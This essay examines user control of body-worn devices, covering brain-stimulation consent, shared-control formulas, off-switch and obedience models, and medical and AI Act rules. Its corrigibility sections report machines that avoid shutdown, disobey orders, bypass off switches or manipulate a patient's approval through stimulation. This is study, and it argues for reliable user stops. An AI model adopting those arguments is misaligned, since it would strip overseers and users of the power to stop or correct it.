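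Consent to psychiatric treatment is a long process. Leentjens, Schruers and colleagues (2021), in *Ethische aandachtspunten bij de verdere ontwikkeling van psychiatrische diepe hersenstimulatie*, explain that finding settings that work can take a long time, and that patients must stay involved during this time without seeing a benefit. Their capacity to consent may also fluctuate. Someone with a severe addiction may move between intoxication and withdrawal with too little time in between to make a considered decision. Clinics could partly address this by agreeing on a range of settings with the patient while the patient is well, and asking again before going outside it.

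The same approach should apply to software updates. An update that fixes a fault may need only an explanation. But the patient should agree beforehand to any update that changes which brain signal the device follows, how quickly it responds or how much current it may deliver, because these changes alter the treatment. Even a more accurate detector could cause a depression device to start treating moods it previously left untreated.

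Patients also need to know what stopping involves. They can skip or stop a drug themselves, but Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that people with DBS depend largely on a doctor to change their settings. Stopping can also bring symptoms back quickly. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man with OCD who became anxious about his failing battery and switched the stimulator off to save power. Within 24 hours he had relapsed completely, and he recovered after turning it back on. A right to withdraw is more useful if the clinic has agreed in advance how to reduce the current and whom the patient can call if they regret stopping.

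Meier and D'Sa think it conceivable that some initially reversible effects of brain stimulation become permanent after prolonged use, and they want doctors to warn patients of this possibility. Surgeons can remove the electrodes, but scarring in the brain is likely to remain.

Patients can also lose a device they want to keep. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a 2026 review, reports that surgeons had to remove the device from a participant in a pilot study of alcohol addiction because of an infection, and that devices can also be removed when patients have trouble complying with a study's requirements. Few centres offer psychiatric DBS, so a patient whose clinic closes its programme may have nowhere nearby to go for adjustments or a new battery. Before the operation, doctors and patients should plan for the loss of stimulation, since a patient who has just lost it may be too ill to arrange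 other treatment.

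## Formal rules for when a machine should defer

The designers of the devices described so far mostly chose their own ways of settling conflicts between device and user. The EPFL hand, for example, returns control of a finger to the user once the hand's target and the user's differ by more than 50 degrees. Researchers in robotics and AI have tried to state more general rules. One rule returns control to the user when user and machine disagree too much. Another lets the machine change a command only as far as safety requires. A third proposal, the off-switch game, models when a machine does better by letting a person stop it.

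Researchers have tested the first two on robots and in simulations, not on human bodies, and the off-switch game is a purely mathematical model. When a person steers a robot with a joystick, the robot does not move the person's hand. But a device that moves the arm giving it commands changes the signal it reads, and the software may interpret the device's own push as the user's intent.

### Returning control when user and machine disagree

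In its simplest form, a disagreement threshold compares the user's command, *u*ₕ, with the machine's, *u*ₘ. If the gap exceeds a limit *d*, the machine follows the user:

if |*u*ₕ − *u*ₘ| > *d*, then *u* = *u*ₕ

Linear blending would keep mixing in the machine's command however far it was from the user's. With a threshold, a user who pushes hard enough gets full control.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Trajectron*, use a smoother version for a robot arm. Their software predicts from the arm's recent motion which object the user wants, then pulls the arm towards it. The strength of the pull depends on the angle *φ* between the user's command and the direction of the object:

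*a* = max(cos *φ*, 0)

*w*′ = √(*a* × *w*)

Here *a* is the agreement between user and machine, *w* reflects the software's confidence in its prediction, and *w*′ is the final weight of the machine's pull. The pull disappears when the user steers 90 degrees or more away from the predicted object. Because of the square root, it fades slowly before that. At 60 degrees the user still faces 71% of the full weight, and at 80 degrees, 42%.

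The rule also compares only directions. When the user lets go of the joystick, the command is zero and has no direction, so the formula is undefined. Designers have to decide separately what letting go means, though it may be the most important command for a device that moves a body.

Ten novices used the system to guide a robot arm to four cubes. Their average time fell from 9.36 seconds without help to 7.17 seconds with it, about the same as with an older method. Song and colleagues also replayed ten recorded movements in which someone headed for one object and then switched to another. The new software detected the switch better than the older method did. But when the researchers added noise of up to two centimetres to the movements, which a user with a tremor might produce all the time, the new software misclassified the noise as a change of intent and became less accurate than the older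 method.

Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, accept this criticism of thresholds, including their own earlier one. A command that exceeds the threshold may still be noise, they write, and nothing in theory tells a designer where to set it. Their replacement weighs the user's command against the prediction according to how uncertain each one is. For a single predicted path, the rule is:

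*u* = *m* + *K*(*u*ₕ − *m*), where *K* = *σ*ₘ² / (*σ*ₘ² + *σ*ₕ²)

The predicted command is *m*, with uncertainty *σ*ₘ², and *σ*ₕ² is the noise in the user's controls. Suppose the software predicts "straight on" (0) and the user steers fully right (1). If *σ*ₘ² and *σ*ₕ² are equal, *K* is 0.5 and the robot turns halfway. If *σ*ₘ² is one tenth of *σ*ₕ², *K* is 1/11 and the robot barely turns. The full system considers several possible paths, so a command can also make a different path more likely. It then rules out paths that would hit something.

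Twenty-six novices steered a simulated robot around obstacles with a keyboard. They crashed in 5.4% of trials when they steered unaided and in none with the new system, which 19 of them preferred. But in 2.7% of trials with the system, users had still not reached the goal after 100 inputs. This never happened in unaided trials. In some of these failures, the system kept blocking a user who wanted to go around an obstacle the other way. In others, it trapped the robot near an object the user did not want. Song and colleagues attribute these failures to training the system on paths from a planning program rather than from these users, which led it to treat some human choices as improbable. They expect training on each user's own data to prevent this.

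They also tested the system with two monkeys that steered a virtual robot through brain implants. Whenever the decoded command would have caused a collision, the system took full control for three steps, or about 0.15 seconds. The success rate rose from 42.0% to 71.5%. The monkeys' signals were so noisy that overriding them often helped. Such noise is also the best argument for giving software more authority over a device that a paralysed person controls with an implant.

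Weighing uncertainties makes better use of noisy commands than a fixed threshold does, but it doesn't guarantee the user control. Even a clear command may have little effect if the software is confident and wrong. A device on someone's body could use this weighting for ordinary assistance and keep a threshold, or a separate stop, that works however confident the software is.

*Robot Trajectron V3* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest version, extends the method to grasping with a robot arm. Its software uses the gaps between commands to update its estimate and keep helping, which saves effort for people who steer with a chin or head joystick. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports as a benefit that operators spent 60.4% less time steering. Applied to a user's body, the same design would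 treat a user who had stopped giving commands as wanting the movement to continue.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Minimal intervention does not require the machine to guess a goal. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, have the controller solve a small problem at every step. In simplified form, it chooses the command *u* that minimizes

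(*u* − *u*ₕ)²

on the condition that the next state lies in a safe set *S*. If the user's command is already safe, the answer is that command, unchanged. Suppose 20 degrees per second is the highest safe speed for a joint near its limit. A user who asks for 15 gets 15, and one who asks for 30 gets 20.

The safe set contains only states from which permitted commands can keep the system safe from then on. A robot speeding towards a wall leaves the set once it can no longer brake in time, so the controller has to step in earlier than a simple collision check would. The researchers calculate the set in advance, allowing for disturbances up to a known size. The remaining calculation takes about 1.8 milliseconds per step.

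Sixty-six people tested the controller by using a joystick to steer a simulated robot, a small circle with momentum, through a maze. Each person did the task with the controller on and off, after two minutes of practice in each condition, and half started with it on. The robot never collided when the controller was on. With it on, participants also reported less workload on all six workload questions, felt safer and finished faster, even though the unaided times included only collision-free runs. Several explained that they dared to take shorter routes with the controller on.

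Participants also agreed more strongly that the robot "accurately followed my actions" when the controller was on, even though that was the only condition in which software changed their commands. The controller made few changes and prevented frustrating crashes, so the rating may mostly reflect the good result.

People who used the controller first were slower afterwards without it than people who started unaided. Chaubey and colleagues see this as a possible sign of reliance. Such reliance would be a drawback in rehabilitation, where the aim is often for patients to manage without the device.

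The team then ran five trials on a real robot arm, which moved a 19-millimetre peg through passages 32 millimetres wide without hitting the walls. The guarantee depends on knowing how the machine responds to commands. The method assumes this response is fixed and linear, which is reasonable for a robot arm at low speed. But a stimulated muscle tires, and its response changes as the electrodes shift, so the controller would need wide safety margins and would intervene more often.

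Minimal intervention also protects only the command the controller receives. If software decodes the user's EMG incorrectly, the controller will still pass on the resulting command as long as the movement is safe. For example, if a hand brace closes when its wearer wants it open, the rule would change nothing, because no joint exceeds its limit and nothing collides. Whoever defines the safe set also decides which of the user's commands the device may refuse. Cutting power to a leg that is carrying weight lies outside the safe set, so the controller would override a request for immediate shutoff.

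### When a machine gains by letting a person stop it

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask whether a machine that aims to benefit a person has a reason of its own to let that person switch it off. The machine has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. The plan has some value *U* to the person, which may be negative, and the machine does not know *U* exactly. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

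*Δ* = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E means the average over everything the machine considers possible, and *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value *U* go ahead. If the person stops every harmful plan and no good one, *Δ* is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine is unsure whether the plan is good or harmful, because the person's decision then supplies information that the machine lacks.

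Suppose a muscle stimulator is about to move someone's arm. The movement is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −10) = −1.2, so by its own estimate the machine should do nothing. If it waits and the user vetoes only the harmful movements, without missing any, the expected value is 0.8.

Real users make mistakes. In this example, 80% of movements are good and worth 1 each, 20% are harmful and worth −10 each, and a stopped movement is worth 0. If the user stops 90% of harmful movements and wrongly stops 10% of good ones, the average value is (0.8 × 0.9 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.1 × −10) = 0.52. If movements are so fast that the user stops only 10% of the harmful ones, the average value falls to (0.8 × 0.9 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.9 × −10) = −1.08.

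| What the machine does | Harmful movements stopped | Good movements stopped | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | None | None | −1.2 |
| Does nothing | All | All | 0 |
| Waits for a perfect veto | All | None | 0.8 |
| Waits for a good but imperfect veto | 90% | 10% | 0.52 |
| Waits for a veto that usually comes too late | 10% | 10% | −1.08 |

With the late veto, the user stops good and harmful movements equally often, so a stop no longer gives any information about whether a movement was harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to lightning striking the machine. The late veto cancels a tenth of all movements at random, which leaves nine-tenths of the value of acting at once.

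A veto protects the user only if the user can give it in time. In this example, waiting is better than doing nothing only if the user stops at least 64% of the harmful movements. The Chicago muscle stimulator can meet this standard before a plan starts, because it waits for the user's "continue". Myo-Action's burst of current ends too soon for a stop button to help. A designer can announce the movement earlier, start it slowly or make it weak enough to do little harm. If none of these is possible, then by this calculation, leaving the movement out is better.

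The original model makes late vetoes look rarer than they are. To represent human error, it uses:

*π*(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

A higher *β* means a more error-prone person. The formula makes mistakes most likely when little is at stake. With *β* at 1, a person would let a movement worth −10 go ahead about once in 22,000 times. But someone whose arm is already moving fails to stop it in time because they react too slowly, and danger does not shorten reaction time enough to help.

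Slow responses can also look like poor judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch, but they add that this argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability". But in the formula, a confused user and a clear-headed user with weak hands can have the same error rate. A device that learned only that a user's stops were unreliable might give them less weight, when the right response would be to provide a switch the user can operate.

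### When waiting causes the harm

When someone wearing an exoskeleton starts to fall, waiting for a human decision and switching off can both cause harm, whereas the off-switch game assumes that both are harmless.

Suppose the software detects a fall and is right with probability 0.8. An unprevented fall has a value of −10. Catching the wearer at once prevents the harm, but an unnecessary catch is an unpleasant jolt with a value of −1. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.2 × −1 = −0.2, and doing nothing has an expected value of 0.8 × −10 = −8. If the device waits for a veto decision that is always correct, but the delay makes half of the needed catches fail, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 × −10 = −4.

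Even a perfect veto could save only 0.2 here, by preventing unnecessary jolts. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the delay spoiled fewer than one catch in 40. The case for acting immediately therefore holds even if the wearer has good judgement, because they might hit the ground before they can decide.

With these values, catching the wearer is better than doing nothing only if more than about 9% of alarms are real falls. People bend, sit and step off kerbs far more often than they fall, so even a fairly accurate detector could miss this threshold in daily life. The wearer can still choose beforehand whether the device should catch them and how sensitive it should be.

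### The case against full obedience

The exception for falls is based on time. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue more broadly that people sometimes give orders that do not serve their own preferences, so a machine that always obeys is limited by its user's worst orders. In their example, a self-driving car should defer to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

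In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action. The robot does not know the person's preferences, but it can learn about them from the orders and then choose the action that seems best. The researchers define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the average value of its own choice minus the value of the action the person ordered:

*Δ*ₐ = E[*R*(robot's choice) − *R*(order)]

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that if a robot's model of a person is correct, acting on its own estimate of what the person wants is, on average, at least as good for the person as following every order. Full obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. To do better than the orders themselves, the robot must sometimes disobey them. In the long run, the more mistakes a person makes, the more they gain from a robot that sometimes disobeys.

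The argument supports some everyday corrections by a device on the body. When a person with a tremor reaches for a glass, many of the commands they send do not match what they want, so a device that smooths them out serves the person better than one that reproduces every shake. This device corrects how the person moves towards a goal they still have. But the proof applies equally to a device that replaces the goal, which is much harder to accept.

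### A machine with the wrong model of its user

The main reply to this argument comes from the same paper. The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person, which Milli and colleagues think a real robot will almost certainly lack. In simulations, when they removed some of the features the person cared about from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a fully obedient one. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still gained from its autonomy.

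An exoskeleton's software might model balance, speed and effort but not pain. If a strap is cutting into the wearer's leg and they ask for a short, uneven step, the software would rate the step as inefficient. It could then wrongly treat the request as a mistake and disobey it, because its model leaves out pain.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot should stay obedient. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, while calculating what it would have done after seeing each order. If the robot's model cannot account for the orders, the model probably leaves out something the person cares about, and the robot should stay obedient. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

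*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a faulty robot could pass this test. Suppose its software records a better action and a worse one under the same label. The robot would predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial period and then keep choosing the worse action. A prosthetic hand that recorded "loosen slightly" and "let go" as the same command could make this mistake.

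Carey also examines how useful an off switch is when the robot's goals contain an error. In one example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has used a plus sign instead of a minus sign. In half of those cases, the faulty robot ignores the order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. This contributes −2.5 to the average, and since the person can never score more than 2, they lose on average whatever orders they give. If the robot has a hard-wired override, the person can get 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

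The override also fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously, and a design that gives the rest of the system no incentive to bypass it. The independent switch that Teslasuit recommends follows a similar principle. The module would be harder to keep simple in a powered leg, because it could not just cut the power.

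Later work mostly narrows the conditions under which uncertainty alone makes a machine defer:

- Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a machine that knows things the person does not. Even with a perfectly rational person, the best policy for both sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown. Letting the two exchange limited messages never lowers the expected benefit, but it can make the machine defer less.
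- *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person makes mistakes, a machine must be uncertain about their preferences if it is to leave its off switch working. Software that produces a single best guess, with no measure of doubt, fails this condition.
- Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that even an uncertain machine might not value learning, or might not be sure of learning what people really prefer.
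- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states a general "no-go" result for machines that simply maximize expected reward. In its setup, shutdown earns nothing, while some outcomes that people consider catastrophic still earn a reward.

Garber and colleagues' result is the most relevant to the body because a device often has more information than its user in the moment. An exoskeleton, for example, may detect a slipping foot before the wearer feels it. A brief warning would help the wearer but would not ensure that the device defers to the wearer's response. Neth's second point also applies, since a user who says "stop" may mean "slower", "not now" or "never do that again", and the software may learn the wrong meaning.

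These results show that designers should not rely on the intent-estimating software to decide whether to obey a stop command. They do not prove that existing stimulators or exoskeletons resist being switched off. Most of these devices run fixed control rules and have no way to disable a switch.

### A refusal is more than evidence

These models treat the person's preferences as fixed, but brain stimulation can change what a patient wants. A machine that scored itself by the patient's later approval could raise its score by using stimulation to make the patient approve.

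These formal rules also treat a refusal mainly as information about costs and benefits. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together ensure a preference-learning machine obeys a shutdown request, and one is that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed. In the worked example, the user who wrongly stops 10% of good movements loses 0.08 on average. But suppose she stops the device from opening a jar because she wants to do it herself or doesn't want anything moving her arm just then. Although the movement would have been safe and useful, it is odd to call her refusal an error.

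A person's claim over their own body rules out moving them against their will, whatever the expected benefit. A designer could add a penalty for such movements, but a device with a penalty of 5 would still override the user whenever it expected a benefit greater than 5. Minimal intervention offers a better mathematical form for the claim. The machine would maximize expected benefit while making no movement the user has refused, so the refusal would limit it as a wall limits Chaubey and colleagues' robot.

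Such a rule would still need a brief exception for a leg in mid-step. The difficult case is a wearer who has deliberately turned off fall protection and then starts to fall. If the refusal is a strict limit, the device must let them fall, even when it could prevent a broken hip with a jolt. A designer who makes the device catch them anyway is weighing benefits again and putting the device's estimate above a decision the wearer had plenty of time to make.

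## What law and standards say about control and refusal

Some law supports a wearer who has deliberately turned off fall protection. Competent adults may refuse medical treatment, and the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on biomedicine lets patients withdraw their consent at any time. New York's highest court wrote in the 1914 Schloendorff case that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to their own body.

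That right binds doctors and hospitals, but it does not ensure that a device has a stop button or that the button works in time. Product rules cover those features. They bind manufacturers and mostly treat stopping as a way to prevent injury. They offer much less to a user who wants to stop a safe movement after changing their mind.

### Brain stimulators

The main international standard for adaptive stimulators is IEC 60601-1-10, published as IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007). It covers medical devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust their own output to control it, whatever the type of software, from simple linear controllers to neural networks. The standard describes such a device as a loop. An operator's command sets a reference value, *w*, and a sensor supplies a feedback value, *f*. The controller acts on the difference:

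*e* = *w* − *f*

The comparison can also mean checking whether *f* lies within a range. This fits adaptive deep brain stimulation well, where the clinician's thresholds are the reference and the beta rhythm is the feedback.

The patient's wishes are not part of this loop unless the patient is also the operator. The standard classifies other influences on the loop as disturbances, which it calls "undesired, independent, and most frequently unpredictable" from the controller's perspective. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists the patient's movements as a possible disturbance, along with meals and other treatments. That makes sense for an anaesthesia machine, whose patient is unconscious, but a person with Parkinson's disease is awake and may have moved on purpose.

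The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers follow the IEC standard or an equivalent method. Its advice on stopping mainly covers the fallback mode, which a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. If a sensor comes loose from a drug pump, for example, the pump might continue at a preset rate and alert the user to the reason. Similarly, when a patient pauses the adaptive mode on Medtronic's stimulator, the current returns to a constant level.

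Under the FDA guidance, a device in fallback mode should not impede the user from safely taking over treatment, and designers should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. This is the closest the guidance comes to a right of override, but it has three large gaps. A fault triggers the fallback, but a patient's change of mind does not. The "user" may be a doctor or nurse, and the guidance does not require that patients have their own controls. The guidance is also not binding, and the FDA explains that "should" means only a recommendation. Parts of it may apply to implants, but it leaves their long-term use to other guidance.

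The advice on alarms is more useful to patients. If a controller keeps one measurement steady by delivering more and more treatment, the patient may get worse without any alarm going off. The FDA therefore recommends showing the present and past doses, and warning the user when the device approaches its limits or changes mode. With an adaptive stimulator, such a display would show the patient when the electrical current had changed.

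The guidance also recommends a log of mode changes, clinicians' interventions and inputs to the controls. After an injury, investigators could then check whether the patient had pressed stop. For machine-learning software, the FDA offers little specific advice beyond asking manufacturers to describe the model and its training data and to discuss their plans with the agency.

The FDA cites edition 1.2 of the IEC standard, from July 2020, which consolidates the 2007 text with later amendments. IEC's entry for the planned second edition, *Medical electrical equipment*, lists a working-group draft. The entry for the same project from DIN, the German standards body, also titled *Medical electrical equipment*, gives the project's start date as 12 January 2026. The new edition could treat a patient's refusal as a command rather than a disturbance.

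### Exoskeletons and prosthetic hands

IEC 80601-2-78, first published in 2019, covers rehabilitation robots, including medical exoskeletons. It builds on the general standard for medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1, which requires manufacturers to provide a way to release the patient quickly and safely after a breakdown, a power failure or an emergency stop. Safe release matters for a powered leg because cutting the power in mid-step can cause a fall.

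US rules for powered leg exoskeletons are weaker on this point. They require manufacturers to test manual override controls "if present", so this requirement doesn't apply to an exoskeleton without an override. They also require training for the user and a companion, so the companion may be the one who stops the device.

An exoskeleton sold to healthy walkers falls under a different standard, ISO 13482, which covers personal-care robots. Its 2014 edition includes wearable robots that assist movement. It calls for an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which the robot's safety system triggers. The device's purpose determines which standard applies, so the same hip motors could come under one standard in a device for stroke patients and another in a device for hikers.

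Prosthetic hands fit none of these standards well. The rehabilitation standard excludes artificial limbs. The closed-loop standard covers devices that control something they measure in the body. A prosthetic hand instead uses the muscle signal as a command and controls its own fingers. In the United States, most components of artificial limbs are in the lowest risk class and reach the market without FDA review. A hand that fails to release its grip is usually less dangerous than a knee that buckles, but its user has no specific rule to rely on when the software does not act on a signal to open.

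| Device | Nearest thing to a right to stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive brain stimulator | User can take over in a fallback mode (FDA guidance) | Not binding, and the user may be a clinician |
| Medical exoskeleton | Quick and safe release (IEC 60601-1) | Written for emergencies, not for a change of mind |
| Exoskeleton for healthy users | Emergency stop (ISO 13482) | Manufacturers can choose another way to show safety |
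| Prosthetic hand | General duty to sell a safe product | No specific rule on release |

### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closer to granting a general power to stop. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-relying on it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

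An AI medical device counts as high-risk if EU law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, as it does for most devices above the lowest risk class. EU law puts closed-loop therapeutic devices in the highest class, so a brain stimulator that used machine learning to set its current would count as high-risk. Powered prosthetic hands are usually in the lowest class, so a hand that uses a neural network to select its grip could fall outside Article 14.

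Medtronic's current adaptive stimulator may fall outside the Act for another reason: the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The stimulator follows thresholds set by a clinician, and it is doubtful whether that counts as AI. A patient would hardly notice whether the stimulation followed a learned model or two thresholds.

The duty does not apply to these devices yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for high-risk AI in medical devices and machinery now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment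 apply from 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the first such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest were still in development. Manufacturers therefore have no harmonised standard for what a stop button should do or how fast it should work.

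Devices already on the market also get a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendments clarify it. Under the original Act, existing high-risk systems have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A patient could therefore receive an implant in 2027 and live for years with a device that Article 14 doesn't cover.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendments from the other direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. Her first objection is less persuasive for a device that moves someone's leg than for office software. But she has a point about the delay, because two more years will not by themselves settle what oversight means when the device is attached to the person overseeing it.

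### When the overseer is also the body

Article 14 works best when a system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to act on it, as when a radiologist disregards a wrong label on a scan. A muscle stimulator's output is the movement itself, so the wearer cannot disregard it. The wearer can reject a plan in advance, as with the Chicago system, or try to stop the movement once it has started, but a burst as short as Myo-Action's is impossible to stop.

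It is also unclear who the overseer is. The Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A rehabilitation clinic could assign it to a therapist, who would hold the stop button while a patient wears the exoskeleton. Article 14 does not expressly give the patient a button too. A patient who uses the device at home for purely personal purposes does not count as such an organization, so there may be nobody with a duty to assign an overseer. The manufacturer would still have a duty to make oversight possible.

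The overseer's judgement can also be unreliable. Under Article 14, designers are to help people notice when they trust a system too much. Some of the Chicago participants found purposes for movements that were planted errors, and a person whose brain stimulation has made them manic may see nothing wrong with the setting. In closed-loop stimulation, an error in the model can directly alter treatment, so *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a recent review, recommends active and well-informed oversight, not just nominal approval.

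One sensible reading of Article 14 would split oversight between a clinician and the patient. The clinician could monitor the patient's long-term settings and watch for changes in judgement, while the patient kept an immediate stop that nobody else could disable. The Act permits this arrangement but does not require it.

### A stimulator built at home

Far fewer rules apply once a device has no medical purpose. Suppose hobbyists in Ohio and Lyon each follow the Human Operator project's instructions and connect a general-purpose language model to electrodes on their own forearm.

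US law defines a medical device broadly enough to include many products intended to affect a function of the body, even if they treat no disease. A company would probably need FDA clearance before selling a finished version of the stimulator. The Ohio hobbyist sells nothing, so the agency's review before sale does not apply. People with diabetes have been in a similar position for about a decade, connecting glucose sensors to insulin pumps with homemade software. In 2019, the FDA issued a public warning after a patient using unauthorized equipment had an insulin overdose.

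In the EU, a product generally needs a medical purpose to count as a medical device. A short list of exceptions includes equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, but not muscle stimulators. A brain-stimulating headband sold to improve concentration therefore has to meet medical device rules, while an armband that closes the wearer's fist for a video game may have to meet only general product safety and electrical rules.

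| Who | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Person who builds one for their own use | No review before use | No AI Act duties for purely personal use |
| Company that sells one for games or learning | Probably needs FDA clearance | General product safety rules |
| Company that sells one for rehabilitation | FDA medical device rules | Medical device rules, and Article 14 from August 2028 if the device is high-risk |
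| Company that supplies the language model | No federal rule specific to muscle stimulation | Duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation |

The gaming armband would probably stay outside Article 14 even after 2028, because it is on neither of the Act's lists of high-risk uses. The Act's duties for general-purpose models cover matters such as documentation and copyright and, for the most capable models, serious large-scale risks. None requires a model to stop sending commands when a wearer says "stop", and the supplier may not know that the model's output is reaching anyone's muscles.

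There is a reasonable case for not regulating hobbyists, because they chose the risk, they can remove the electrodes, and a ban on experimenting on one's own arm would be hard to enforce. That case no longer holds once they put the electrodes on a friend, who may not know that the instructions mention no stop command. It is weakest for the company that sells the armband, which is much better placed than its customers to build in a stop switch that bypasses the software.

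### An employer's wishes

An employer or other third party may also want something from the user's body. Mueller and colleagues discuss a system that moves office workers' hands away from the keyboard to make them take regular breaks. An employer facing a deadline could override the breaks, or workers could feel pressure to switch the system off. If workers switched it off, the device would register a genuine command from its user, and nothing in the signal would show the employer's influence.

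The scenario is hypothetical, but the same problem could arise with an exoskeleton in a warehouse. Unlike a hard hat, an exoskeleton moves the worker's body, so one set to a faster pace could push someone to keep working when they wanted to slow down. Employers can often require protective equipment, and one who believes an exoskeleton prevents back injuries may wrongly see it as equivalent to a hard hat.

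The AI Act would help only in part. Its high-risk category for employment covers software that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour, so an exoskeleton that reported lifting speeds to a manager might qualify. One that only supported the arms would not qualify on that ground. Employers who use high-risk systems must inform the workers affected, but that duty does not include asking for their agreement. The employer also assigns the overseer, so it could give the stop control to a shift supervisor. A better rule would let an employer require passive support but leave the worker to decide when any powered movement starts and stops.

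### A maker that refuses repairs

A user can also lose control because the device stops working and nobody will fix it. The news site 404 Media reported such a case in September 2024. Michael Straight, a paralysed former jockey, had walked more than 370,000 steps in a ReWalk exoskeleton over about ten years. A battery problem then disabled its watch-like controller. The manufacturer, by then called Lifeward, told him that it no longer serviced machines more than five years old. It repaired the exoskeleton only after the case drew public attention.

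The faulty part was the one Straight used to command the exoskeleton, so he could not control its legs, even though they might have been sound. Device standards address in detail whether a user can stop a movement, but they barely address whether the user can still start one years later.

Manufacturers have good reasons to end support. Old parts become scarce, and a badly repaired exoskeleton could drop its wearer. But those reasons are weak for a minor fault in a controller, and a company that declines a repair can at least release the parts and instructions to someone else. A 2022 Colorado law requires manufacturers of powered wheelchairs to do this, but it does not cover exoskeletons. Mueller and colleagues also raise the problem of discontinued support, and suggest that regulators may need to ensure continued maintenance.

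### An intruder in the implant

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, consider what it would mean for someone to take unauthorized control of a brain implant. At the time, they knew of no such attack on a deep brain stimulator, although researchers had documented attacks on other implanted devices. Clinicians already control most of the settings on a patient's stimulator, but with permission.

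The paper works through three invented cases. In one, Alex has Parkinson's disease, and a malicious stranger stops or changes his stimulation. This case is the simplest because Alex wants to move and the stranger prevents him.

Betty has severe anorexia and agreed to stimulation, which seems to be helping her eat. She then becomes reluctant to continue because she sees anorexia as part of who she is, and her parents wonder whether they could take over the device. Pugh and colleagues argue that well-intentioned interference might in some circumstances increase some aspects of a person's autonomy, and that whether it does depends on what autonomy requires. If the stimulation led Betty to want to eat and to approve of wanting it, she would pass Frankfurt's test. Under "externalist" theories, how the desire arose also matters, and a desire that her parents secretly produced would probably fail.

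Even if secret stimulation made Betty freer in some sense, it would be a bad way to help her. If her illness has taken away her capacity to decide, doctors and courts have procedures for treating her openly, with someone checking the decision. If she still has capacity, her parents would be overriding a valid refusal.

Carl's stimulator relieves his tremor but makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home, as a careful user should. An intruder switches it on while he is in town, and he sexually harasses someone. His doctors and the police soon learn of the tampering. Carl feels much the same after the stimulation ends and begins to doubt which version of himself is the real one.

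Regulators treat this mainly as a security problem. The FDA's closed-loop guidance lists cybersecurity threats among the hazards manufacturers should consider, and since 2023 US law has required makers of connected devices to give the agency a plan for dealing with them. The log the guidance recommends would also matter to someone like Carl, who would need evidence that the command was not his.

### Who answers for an unintended movement

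Mueller and colleagues ask who is responsible if a faulty muscle stimulator swings its wearer's arm into a bystander: the wearer, the hardware engineer, the software developer, the interface designer or the manufacturer. They also cite earlier work that found people judge humans by their intentions and computers by their outcomes, and a court judging a stimulated movement would be dealing with both a human and a computer.

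Criminal law offers the wearer some protection. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states have based their criminal laws, requires a voluntary act. It excludes reflexes, convulsions and other movements that do not come from the person's own effort or determination. A punch that electrodes produced while the wearer was sitting still would fit that exclusion.

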